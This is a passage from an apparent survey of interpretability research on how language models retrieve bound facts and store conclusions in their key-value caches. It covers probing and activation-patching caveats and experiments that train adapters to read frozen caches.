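They distinguish three ways of finding an answer. Positional retrieval uses a group's place in the list, such as "second". Lexical retrieval uses the word in the question, so "Ann" leads to whatever the text pairs with Ann. Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer that comes from the answer's own token and leads back to it. "Positional" here refers to an order the model has computed and stored, as in the lookback experiments, not to the rotary encoding that Feng and Steinhardt altered.

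The causal mask makes the reflexive route necessary. In "Tim loves tea", the entry at "tea" can contain information about Tim, but the entry at "Tim" can't contain information about tea. The model can therefore use a lexical match at "tea" to answer "What does Tim love?", but has no such match at "Tim" for "Who loves tea?". To answer the second question, it uses a pointer to "Tim" that attention copied into the entry at "tea" while the model read the list. The word "tea" in the question picks up this pointer and passes it to the final token, which uses it to attend to "Tim".

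To separate the three routes, the researchers patched the final token's vector just before the layer where the model fetches the answer. The recipient's list was Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea, and its question was about Tim. The donor's list was Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea, and its question was about Ann. Each route predicts a different answer:

| Route | What the donor's vector would carry | Recipient's answer |
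|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

The recipient could also answer "pie" if the vector already contained the word. To test this, the researchers gave the donor an answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the recipient's text. The recipient did not output "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer to a word that wasn't there. When they patched one layer later, the recipient did output "cod", so by then the vector contained the word itself.

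The researchers also stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it, and accuracy on reflexive retrieval fell to 6%. For lexical retrieval, they stopped the word from attending to any item in the list, and accuracy was still 90%. Reflexive retrieval needs a pointer that has to come from the list, while a lexical match needs only the word itself.

### Why position blurs in the middle

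With 20 groups, the positional route determined the answer almost alone at the two ends of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the position the donor indicated, so the model seemed to locate that position only approximately.

Probes suggest why. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained classifiers to read a group's place in the list from the model's vectors. The first and last groups were easy to tell apart from the others, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The number of groups matters more than the length of the text, since padding shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-group list changed the results little. It is not yet known why models represent the middle of a list so coarsely.

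The researchers then fitted a formula for the score that the model gives group i as the answer:

scoreᵢ = P · bell(i) + L · [i is the lexical match] + R · [i is the reflexive match]

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. bell(i) is a bell curve centred on the group that the positional signal indicates, and its width depends on the place in the list. P, L and R are weights fitted to the data, and L and R can vary with place. The next table shows how closely several versions reproduced the answer probabilities of Gemma-2-2B, where 1 means identical distributions. The text described musicians at a festival, giving each one's name, style of music and instrument, in that order.

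| Version of the formula | Asked for name | Asked for style | Asked for instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

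The mix of routes depends on what the question asks for. Names come first in each group, so finding them relies on the reflexive route, while instruments come last and rely on the lexical one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that their full formula scores 0.95 on average, while exact position scores 0.44. Part of that gap comes from treating position as exact, since a blurred position with no other route averages 0.76. The scores compare averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of signals, so 0.95 is not the share of individual answers that the formula predicts.

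These experiments deliberately made the routes conflict. In normal use they all lead to the same group, and when the researchers made the positional route agree with one of the others, the model consistently chose that group. Spreading about 10,000 tokens of filler through the list weakened the lexical route and almost eliminated the positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

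Newer models may bind traits to entities differently. *Slot Machines* (2026) finds that a token can hold traits of the current entity and of the previous one in nearly perpendicular directions, but that the models it examined made only limited use of the previous entity's traits. Those models struggled with a task that probably requires several bindings on one token, while newer frontier models could do it.

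### What attention weights leave out

An attention weight shows how much of a value a head takes, but not what the value contains. In the story about Bob, the final token attends to "beer" twice. It receives the label "first drink" the first time and the word itself the second, but a map of the weights would show the same token attending to "beer" both times. A head may also give a token a large weight and retrieve very little from it. When Wu and colleagues' models invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, an attention sink. The retrieval score is based on weights alone, so it needs masking experiments to back it up.

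The attention weights also don't show why a key matched. A head might attend to "beer" because it is a drink, because it came first or because it belongs to Bob, and the score combines all these reasons in one number. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating them. The method pairs each query with two keys, one that shares a chosen feature with the query and one that does not, with everything else equal. It multiplies every component of the query by every component of each key, averages the resulting tables over many examples for each type of key, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys carry the chosen feature.

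Lee and colleagues first checked the method on small attention heads trained on data with two known features. Exchanging both features between two keys moved all the attention from one position to the other, while exchanging random directions moved much less. They then found directions for word categories and for binding in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. With these directions, they can split an attention score into the part due to each feature and an unexplained remainder. The method finds only features that a researcher has thought to test, and it explains only the match between query and key. To find out what the head then passed on, researchers still have to intervene on the values or on the vectors that receive them.

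## Does a model store conclusions while it reads?

Retrieval heads and binding labels help a model find something the text states, but often the text only implies the answer. Suppose a shop's policy lets customers cancel only pending orders, and an order has already shipped. A request to cancel that order should be denied, even if the text doesn't state this. A model could work this out at the last token of the prompt by looking up the rule and the order's status. It could also work it out while reading and store the conclusion in the cache entries of later tokens. Li argues that models store conclusions this way, and calls them notes.

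*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reported earlier evidence of this for sentiment. Replacing the attention values across a whole phrase lowered a measure of the model's preference between two answers by 75%. Replacing only those at the commas lowered it by 37%, even though commas express no feeling. Periods also mattered more when irrelevant text followed each phrase. Changing the values at the period had 0.29 times the effect of changing those at the words before it when no irrelevant tokens followed, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 did.

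### One field, four caches

Li's prompts contain a rule and a field whose value decides the correct action. In one, an order's status changes from "pending" to "shipped". In another, the field gives an account role, a rule forbids refunds for suspended users, and the user asks for a refund. That prompt has about 958 tokens, two of which are the field's value. Li changed the value and compared the decisions the model made using each of four caches. The table shows the share of the full change that each cache recovered for Llama-3.1-8B.

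| Cache | What reflects the new value | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Nothing | 0 by definition |
| Field only | The field's own entries | −0.028 |
| Everything after the field | All later entries | 1.0 |
| Full recomputation | The whole prompt | 1 by definition |

When only the field was refreshed, the model kept acting on the old value. The 1.0 in the third row may be less informative. If that cache also contains the new field, it is identical to the fully recomputed cache, because entries before the field can't depend on it.

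In a better test of the later entries, Li kept the field and everything before it, but replaced the later entries with those from a run that had reached the opposite conclusion. The model's decision followed the replacement entries rather than the field, with recoveries of 0.99 on Qwen3-8B, 0.98 on Qwen3-4B and 1.02 on Llama-3.1-8B. In these prompts, the decision therefore depends on what the model stored after the field.

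### A conclusion or a copy?

To test whether the later entries only contain copies of the field's value, Li kept the field at "verified_admin" and changed one token in the rule. One version of the rule forbade refunds for that role and the other forbade them for a different role, so the correct actions were opposite. Replacing the entries after the changed token gave recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 on the same three models, while replacing only the changed token's entry gave −0.007 to 0.007.

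The field was identical in both prompts, so a copy of the field can't explain this result. A copy of the changed token still could, because later entries may have carried the role named in the rule, with the model comparing it to the field only at the last token.

Li tested this possibility in another experiment, which combined both field values with both versions of the rule so that neither one alone predicted the correct action. The average difference between the vectors for the two actions should then represent the action itself. Shifting the vector at one later token along this direction recovered 0.22–0.23 of the decision at layers 12 to 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller on Gemma-2-9B (0.10) and Mistral-7B (0.07), and close to zero on Qwen3-8B. Li attributes the Qwen result to how strongly that model commits to its answer. The evidence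 that entries contain a conclusion, and not just the field value and the rule, is therefore much stronger for Llama than for the other models.

Reading the conclusion is much easier than changing it. Li trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into many learned features, and found one feature that separated the two actions perfectly. Setting that feature to its value for the opposite action changed almost nothing. Setting 30 features together recovered 0.54 of the decision.

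### Which tokens, layers and heads?

Li replaced each later position alone and ranked the positions by the effect, then compared the effect of replacing the top eight at once with that of replacing eight random positions.

| Model | Top eight | Random eight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

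For the first three models, a few positions seem to hold most of the conclusion. But the printed prompt includes about 30 irrelevant rules, so the random positions used as a control fall mostly on filler. A harder control would pick random tokens from the relevant rule and the final instruction. On the order-cancelling task that Li used for Gemma and Mistral, eight random positions recovered about half of the decision, so the information must be more spread out in that task.

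In one prompt that Li examined closely, the most influential positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and parts of the final instruction about how to write the action. That instruction comes after the user's request, so some of the conclusion may form only after the model has processed that request, though still before the last token.

The conclusion also becomes readable in early layers. On a scale where 0 is the first layer and 1 the last, a probe could read it from a later token's vector at a depth of 0.31–0.39. The correct action became stable in the last token's vector only at 0.73–0.77, about twelve layers later. The order was the same in Gemma (0.26 and 0.48) and Mistral (0.19 and 0.47). The size of the gap depends partly on the methods. A trained probe can detect a faint signal, whereas Li tested the last token by applying the model's output step to intermediate layers,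 which detects an answer only when it is close to its final form.

In Llama, middle-layer attention contributed about 60% of the difference between the two conclusions at these tokens, and feed-forward networks contributed the rest. Many heads write the conclusion across many tokens, but fewer heads read it. Li replaced the outputs of selected late-layer heads at the last token with their outputs from the opposite run. In Llama, one head recovered 0.19 of the decision, five recovered 0.59 and twelve recovered 0.78. The top twelve recovered 0.72–0.82 in the other three model families, while random heads recovered almost nothing. These results come from only 12 prompts.

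A last control, called causal scrubbing, replaced activations with ones from other prompts. When all the later entries came from a different prompt with the same conclusion, the decision barely changed. When Li replaced only the entries identified as notes with ones from a prompt with the opposite conclusion, the decision moved 0.68–0.82 of the way to the opposite one. Replacing only the other later entries moved it 0.18–0.32 of the way. Li concludes that the notes alone govern the decision, but the effect of the other entries is too large to support that.

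### Does the field drive under 1% of the decision?

Li states that the field's own keys and values drive less than 1% of the decision. This refers to their direct effect, because the later entries got their information from the field. Even so, the paper's results vary widely.

| Test | Recovery from the field alone |
|---|---|
| Policy decision, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.028 |
| Policy decision, Gemma-2-9B | 0.005 |
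| Policy decision, Mistral-7B | 0.137 |
| Two-step lookup | −0.012 to 0.006 |
| Conversational wording | −0.012 to 0.054 |
| Near-verbatim lookup | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Field inside transplanted memory, Llama-3.1-70B | 0.55 |

The lookup result makes sense, because a question that asks for the field's value needs no conclusion. The result for the 70-billion-parameter model is harder to explain. In that test, Li computed the cache for a document of user facts separately and inserted it shortly before the question. Refreshing only the field gave a recovery of 0.55, and refreshing 16 later tokens as well raised it to 0.84. Transplanting alone probably doesn't explain why the first figure was so high, since a similar test with a transplanted set of instructions gave only about 0.05 on 8- and 9-billion-parameter models. Model size, document type and position could all matter, and the experiments don't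 separate them.

The field can also regain its influence if the model reasons before answering. On Qwen3-8B, refreshing only the field always gave the correct decision when the model wrote out a chain of thought, and never when it answered directly. In one example, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning with the refreshed field, compared with 249 after full recomputation. Evidently the field's entries remain available, and the model reads them when it works through the problem again. "Under 1%" therefore fairly describes direct answers to certain policy questions, but not how models use facts in general.

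Independent tests matter because most of the tasks are synthetic and the paper's only author, a researcher at the company Pine AI, also proposes methods for repairing and splicing caches based on this account. In *Contiguity, Not Importance*, Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026) independently tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models by editing one fact in contexts of about 5,000 tokens. Some questions asked for the edited text itself. Others required the model to use the edited fact to determine which of two unchanged lines in a later table gave the answer.

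Refreshing the edited text and 32 random later positions recovered 0.98–1.00 of the change for the direct questions, but at most 0.08 for the two-step questions. This supports Li's distinction between copied facts and derived conclusions, and makes the exception for lookup clearer.

Mao and colleagues also repeated the test with eight selected positions. On the two-step questions, copying those entries from a correct cache recovered 0.92–0.97, but recomputing them inside the outdated cache recovered only 0.01–0.21. Copied entries include information from the rest of the correct cache, while recomputed entries are calculated from outdated neighbours. Eight copied entries can therefore supply a conclusion even when recomputing only those entries would not produce it.

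Mao and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that punctuation has a special role. When they refreshed the 32 nearest structural tokens, such as delimiters, recovery was 0.13 on Llama and about 0.01 on the other two models. Outdated neighbouring tokens may explain part of this failure, but the researchers also found that the selection left out the content words that accounted for most of the effect. When they moved the table further from the edited fact, 61–71% of the effect was in the table's own text and at most 3% was in the edited passage. In these tasks, the models seem to store the conclusion mainly where the text combines the facts.

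### Tasks where models leave the work until later

A model doesn't always need to store intermediate results. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama-3-8B needs a partial sum to solve problems such as 42 + 20 + 15. In roughly the first half of the layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many problems, which removed information about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the others in just two layers, and never let the earlier tokens exchange information. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. The model therefore doesn't need to store 42 + 20 at an earlier token, although it might still do so when unrestricted.

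Merin (*Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, 2026) looked for a stored sub-answer in an unrestricted model, Qwen2.5-7B. The problems had the form "a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2", and the model had to give the value of a without writing out b. Merin paired problems the model had answered correctly and replaced one problem's vectors with the other's at all five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer, in every layer. If those positions had held b, the model should have used the other problem's b in its answer. This happened in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. Replacing the token for the original digit that differed between the two problems had the predicted effect in 88–90% of pairs.

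In a second version of the test, which could also detect a stored final answer, the model gave the other problem's answer in 8% of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. The model may therefore store some information early, but only weakly, and it mostly goes back to the original digits.

The same model does store an unstated result in another task. Merin asked it for the capital of the country containing a given city, without naming the country. At the city's last token, replacing only the directions that represented the country with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing a random set of directions had no such effect. The model had therefore computed the country while reading the city's name, stored it at that token and used it later.

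Models show a mixture of the two when they read texts with many changing facts. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. The last sentence asked about one box. At the final token, probes of CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the location of every mentioned object were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing.

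Tang and colleagues also couldn't read a box's updated contents from the tokens of the instruction that changed it. The model seems to gather the relevant changes only once the question identifies a box. In principle, a full record of the boxes could still be spread across many entries, where a probe at one token would miss it.

The model does store a simpler piece of information while reading: a tag, added at an object's name in a "remove" instruction, that later makes the object a less likely answer. When Tang and colleagues erased this tag, the model listed the removed object again. Because the tag isn't tied to a box, it can affect answers about the wrong one. If the hat was in Box 3 and the text said to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted it when listing the contents of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

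These results may differ because the tasks differ in how many results the model might need. Li's prompts have one important field and a rule that makes its relevance obvious, whereas tracking seven boxes would mean updating many facts that nobody asks about. This doesn't explain the arithmetic result, where there is only one sub-answer. With such small numbers, the model may have memorised answers to whole combinations of digits, so it wouldn't need the sub-answer.

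### A changed choice that persists in the cache

Models can also carry forward a tendency that doesn't follow from any rule. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, so every number was a valid answer. The model chose 17. When they increased the activation of one neuron in layer 29 at the last position before the answer, the model chose 15.

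Both answers begin with the token "1", and Huang and Liu removed the edit before the model processed that token. From then on, the two runs had the same visible text and the same weights. The edit could affect the second digit only through the keys and values at the edited position in layers 30 to 35. Swapping all of these keys and values between the runs swapped the results exactly, as the architecture requires.

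The edit lowered the odds of "7" over "5" from about 1.48 to 0.97. Partial exchanges showed that the entries in layers 32 and 33 accounted for about 68% of this change, measured in log-odds. Values in those layers accounted for about 54% and keys for about 14%, so the edit mainly altered what the position passed on. This doesn't show that the values contain the number 15, because changes to either keys or values can affect later layers in complicated ways. The researchers don't claim to have found a representation of the complete number.

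Huang and Liu also followed the influence into the heads that read it. In the edited run, they changed the output of head 26 in layer 33 to reflect the unedited values, which reversed 36% of the original change. Doing the same with the layer's other 31 heads had less than a quarter of that effect, although the two interventions at first contributed almost equally to the output. Later feed-forward networks caused nearly all of the difference. When the outputs of the last two were held fixed, the gap shrank from 0.119 to 0.0025 in log-odds. The effect of a stored value therefore depends on later processing as well as on what a head retrieves.

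Huang and Liu chose the example where the answer switches from 17 to 15 after seeing the results. It was the only one of 18 prompts where an intervention had changed the most likely answer, and 17 and 15 were already close in probability there. On a new prompt, a slightly stronger edit still lowered the odds of "7" over "5", but only from about 56,000 to 39,000, and the answer stayed 17.

Another test used differences that arose without editing a neuron. The researchers took conversations in which an earlier number was either 17 or 23 and swapped the cached keys and values for that number between them. With the first digit of the next answer fixed, this closed 0.753 and 0.903 of the gap to the other conversation's probabilities in the two reported results. In a related test, swapping the activation of the single neuron at the decision position closed almost none of the gap. A number the model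 has already seen can thus influence its next choice through the cache, even though the task doesn't require the two to be related.

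## Does a model use everything it stores?

A model can write a value into its cache and never use that value when answering. Probes and patches detect this poorly, because a probe can read information the model doesn't use, and a patch can change an answer without showing what the patched entries contained. Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, instead left the cache as the model had written it and trained the model to read it differently.

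### What a successful probe shows

A probe may do well because it learned the task during its own training, rather than because the model's vectors encode the answer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposed checking this with a control task, which has arbitrary labels that a probe can get right only by memorising them. A probe that does well on the real task and badly on the control task is better evidence of what the model's vectors encode.

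A model may not need the information that a probe can read from its vectors. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors of BERT, an older language model, and measured the effect on its predictions. The size of the effect did not correlate with how well a probe could read the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch inside a single probe. They split the vectors of Gemma-2-9B into features and ranked them by alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random ones. When the researchers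 picked the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12% of answers flipped versus 8.5%. Some gap is expected anyway, because they chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

A probe can find the right answer even when the model gets it wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave a small model, Pythia-1.4B, lists of six pairs and asked for the item that went with one name. The fully trained model got 272 of 400 questions wrong, and a probe named the right item in 225 of those cases. The answer may have been present in the model but lost before the output, though this result alone doesn't establish that.

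Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample. Suppose the correct label Z is 0 or 1, and a model stores Z perfectly but gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0. Whenever that answer is wrong, a probe of the stored vector still gives the correct label. The model makes these errors because of how it compares its scores, not because it has lost information about Z, which can still be read from the second score.

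Information may also be present when a probe fails to find it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the objects' tokens changed the count, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well, but patching the tokens had no effect on it.

### What a successful patch shows

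A patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can show where the model represents the person, but it can't locate whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that is the same in both runs.

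Patching vectors from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the answer, while patching corrupted vectors into a correct run tests whether the model needs the correct ones. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look unimportant.

A patch may also transfer less specific information than the new answer suggests. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) copied vectors from texts with explicit emotion words into texts that conveyed emotion without such words. The models then recognised the emotion of the receiving text, regardless of the emotion in the donor text. The patch apparently signalled that the text was emotional, but not which emotion it expressed. One of the comparisons behind this finding used only eight pairs.

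Patching a single direction instead of a whole vector adds another risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates with a tiny network. For an input x, its three hidden units equal x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. An input of 1 gives the units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching from the second run into the first, but only along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the units to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

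The first unit never affects the output and the second is always 0 in normal use, yet the patch seems to show where the network keeps x. Replacing both units completely would have changed nothing. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case in which patching one direction in a feed-forward layer cut a model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output did not reduce it at all.

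Cache patching usually replaces whole entries, which avoids this problem, but its effects can have several explanations. *SCIT* (2026) lists some of them: the patched keys may redirect attention, the patched values may supply content, or the donor may simply share the answer.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a stricter test. The experiment trained models to write down a running state, changed the internal representation of one written state, and checked whether the model applied the next operation to the changed value. It did, and the result varied correctly with the operation, which would not have happened if the change had merely favoured one answer.

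### A frozen writer and a trained reader

Wu and Shomali's prompts describe a state, change it and ask about it. One line might say "Box F has the needle." Then comes the operation, "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B.", and finally the question, "Box F contains:". The operation line names no item. But the model could attend to the descriptions while reading it, so the line's cache entries may contain the items anyway. The test has three steps:

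1. The unmodified model, called the writer, processes the descriptions and the operation and fills the cache.
2. A mask stops all later tokens from attending to the descriptions, leaving the operation line visible.
3. The same model with a small LoRA adapter, called the reader, processes the question and answers it. Training changes only the adapter, which acts only on the question and answer tokens.

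Training doesn't change the writer, so it can't add anything to the operation line's entries. Any item the reader learns to name must have been recoverable from the original cache. As a control, Wu and Shomali trained other readers on the same examples with the descriptions visible, then masked the descriptions during testing. The table shows the share of correct answers across both boxes and three training runs.

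| Model | Untrained reader | Trained with descriptions visible | Trained with descriptions masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.75–0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.03–0.25 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.25 | 0.78–1.00 |

The untrained readers could still name a box mentioned in the operation every time, so the mask itself doesn't explain their failure. The stored items also had some effect on them. On the smallest model, replacing the operation line's entries with those from a prompt with different items raised the score of that prompt's answer in all 32 test cases, but changed the answer given in only one.

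The researchers repeated the test with short programs that swap two variables, on 300 problems the readers had not seen. The untrained reader got 15% right and the trained ones 61–69%. Accuracy from a filler line after the swap was only 5.5%, even though the model could attend to more text when it processed that line. The values are therefore tied to the operation line and don't spread evenly over everything that follows.

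### Which values can a reader recover?

A program line such as a = b reads b and writes a. Wu and Shomali trained readers to report the values of a, b and two variables the line didn't mention, with all four assignments masked. The average loss fell from 2.34 to 1.09 for a and from 2.39 to 1.14 for b. For the other two variables it ended at about 2.5, not far below the 2.77 expected from guessing among 16 values.

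They then predicted the same pattern for a = b + 1 and tested it by replacing the operation line's entries with those from a donor prompt with different values. The share of answers that followed the donor exceeded the share that followed the recipient by 0.50 for a, 0.65 for b, and zero for an unmentioned variable. A second reader gave similar results. They had originally planned a different comparison, which combined the answers about all three variables and found no effect, because there was nothing for the transplant to change for the unmentioned variable.

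### The untrained model uses the entries as an address

Recovering a value takes training, but the untrained model does use the operation line's entries for something else. Take a recipient prompt with these lines:

a = 14, b = 18, c = 20, d = 11

a = b + 1

The correct new value of a is 19. The donor prompt has the same four values, but its last line is a = c + 1, which gives 21. Wu and Shomali copied the keys and values of that line into the recipient, whose visible text still read a = b + 1. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 21 on 64% of such problems, compared with 0.8% without the transplant. When they also masked the line c = 20, it never answered 21.

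The transplanted entries must have directed the model to the line for c, where it read 20 and added 1, because masking c would have made no difference if the entries had supplied the number 21. Wu and Shomali call this use "routing" and the content an entry can supply directly its "payload". They borrow both terms from the lookback mechanism. Trained readers and an untrained Mistral-7B also used entries for routing.

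A further experiment on the untrained Llama model changed one part of the address at a time. Changing the variable's name redirected 41% of answers, changing its line's position redirected 32%, and changing its value redirected 13%. The value therefore helps the model find the right line, but less than the name or position does.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about swaps without training a reader. In one example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then their contents are swapped. When asked about Box R, Gemma-2-9B retrieved "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it, while information about the boxes passed through the swap sentence and the question.

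Oh and Demberg then took a prompt in which the answer was the first item listed and copied the attention weights of one group of heads into another text. This raised the logit (the raw score before softmax) of "rabbit", the first item in the receiving text, by 6.79. The heads evidently determine where the model attends. The logit of the donor prompt's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26, but that isn't very informative, because copying attention weights doesn't copy any values.

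### Reading the value directly

To test whether the operation line's cache entries hold the value of b, Wu and Shomali masked all four assignments and left only a = b + 1 visible. They then replaced that line's entries with those from a donor in which b was 22, so a reader could answer 23 only by getting the 22 from those entries. Three trained readers did so on 47–51% of problems, versus 12% for the untrained model. In Mistral-7B the figures were 30–33% and 19%, so training adds less there, and the untrained model already has some direct access to the stored value.

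The value is stored at a single token, the "b" in a = b + 1. Transplanting only that token's entry worked as well as transplanting the whole line, and the remaining tokens contributed nothing. Most of the effect came from layers 12 to 15 of Llama's 32, and layers 8 to 11 contributed less. In Mistral, it came from layers 14 to 17.

These are also the token and layers that the untrained Llama uses for routing. With all the text visible, overwriting the entry there lowered the model's accuracy by 75 percentage points. In about half the cases, the model then added 1 to the old value of a, as if the line had read a = a + 1.

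The entry at "b" can't contain the result 23, because the causal mask prevents it from depending on the "+ 1" that follows. When Wu and Shomali asked for b, the readers returned 22, so the entry stores an input to the calculation, and the addition must happen once the question arrives.

The location may also explain why Tang and colleagues got a different result. They could not read a box's updated contents from the instruction that changed it. Their probe on CodeLlama-13B found only 29% of the objects that were present, and only 13% of the objects it reported were there. But they trained it only on the last layer's output, from which the model computes no keys or values, while Wu and Shomali's readers could use every layer. The two studies also used different models and operations, so comparing them cannot show whether the choice of layer caused the difference. A direct test would have to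 train probes on the middle layers.

### How much of the work does the adapter do?

The adapter can't output a value it has no access to, so the trained readers show that the cache contains the information, but not how readable it was before training. An adapter with 13.6 million trained parameters might look the value up, or it might calculate it from a scrambled trace. Wu and Shomali did not test adapters of different sizes or train one on a control task. Training only the parts that form queries and keys worked almost as well as training the full adapter, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from changing where the reader attends. But training only the other parts also worked to some extent, so it remains unclear whether the adapter looks the value up or calculates it.

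The readers probably learned to translate particular stored patterns into particular answers without learning a general method for reading the cache. Those trained on values from 10 to 25 scored 3–17% on values from 30 to 45. Their accuracy held up when only the other values in the prompt were outside the training range, but collapsed when the answer was outside it. Training on values from 10 to 99 raised accuracy on the 30–45 range to 36–47%, but accuracy on values from 200 to 299 stayed below 3%. A reader trained on three box operations answered "nothing" in all 256 tests of a fourth.

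Training also lowered accuracy on new program problems by 2 to 17 percentage points when all the text was visible again. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 97% to between 46% and 89%.

The tasks are mostly synthetic and involve one update at a time. In simple stories about someone moving an object, trained readers recovered its original location from the line about the move 97–100% of the time, compared with 4% for the untrained model. In the mathematics test, the researchers masked the question and the last line of a worked solution. Trained readers then found about 22% of the answers that were not visible elsewhere, compared with 2% for the untrained model. These tests show the same gap in access but don't identify the mechanism.

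MMLU gave the opposite result. With the question masked and only the answer choices visible, the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 60% of the time, close to the 64% it reached with everything visible. When the cache entries for the choices were computed without the question, accuracy was 35%. The unmodified model can therefore make good use of what it stored at the answer choices.

### Why do decisions follow stored conclusions elsewhere?

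Li's policy and order-status experiments seem to contradict the finding about routing, because the model followed transplanted later entries even when the field contradicted them. In Wu and Shomali's comparable test on program swaps, with all the text visible, the untrained model recalculated the answer from the recipient's own values in 82% of cases and gave the donor's result in 1.3%. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

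| | Li | Wu and Shomali |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Apply a rule to a field and choose an action | Swap or copy a value, sometimes adding 1 |
| Answer | One of a few actions | A particular number or item |
| Entries replaced | All tokens after the field, or a selection of them | The operation line |
| Request or question | Comes before the last of the replaced entries | Comes after all of them |
| Measure | Share of the full shift between two actions | Exact answer |

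The task is probably the most important difference. In a swap, the answer is in the text, and the model only has to find it. Li's lookup questions, which asked for a stated value, also drew more on the original field. Deciding whether to allow a refund requires a judgement that the text doesn't contain. The MMLU result fits this distinction, since judging an answer choice means combining it with the question while reading it.

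Timing could also matter. The entries Li replaced include the customer's request and the final instruction, and by that point the prompt has specified what the model has to decide. In Wu and Shomali's prompts, the operation line comes before the question, so the text up to that line doesn't specify which variable the model will need. Nobody has separated the effect of timing from the effect of the task. One could do so by placing the question before the operation in Wu and Shomali's prompts, or by replacing only the entries that precede the request in Li's.

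The measures also differ in sensitivity. Recovery reflects a partial shift between two actions, while an exact-match score changes only when the answer does. In the box experiment, the untrained model did show shifts too small to change its answer. Scoring both studies on the same scale would show how much of the disagreement comes from this difference, though it's hard to see how it could explain a reversal as complete as the one Li reports.

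Li's patches also don't show whether the later entries supply the decision themselves or direct the last token to the text that states it. The rule in one prompt spells out the action to take for a suspended user, and that text stayed visible during the patch, so an entry could have directed the last token to the right clause, much as the transplanted entries directed Wu and Shomali's model to the line for c. Li's shared direction for each action suggests that some entries represent the action itself, but moving along it recovered less than a quarter of the decision. Masking the rule and the field at the moment of decision, with only the later entries visible, would separate the two explanations, but neither study did this.

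## Do models store results for tokens still to come?

The stored conclusions in Li's experiments concern text the model has already read. A cache entry might also hold something that only a later token will need. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, give two explanations for why entries are useful later. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, a position computes information that doesn't help predict the next token but helps with later predictions. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps predict the next token, and later positions happen to need the same information.

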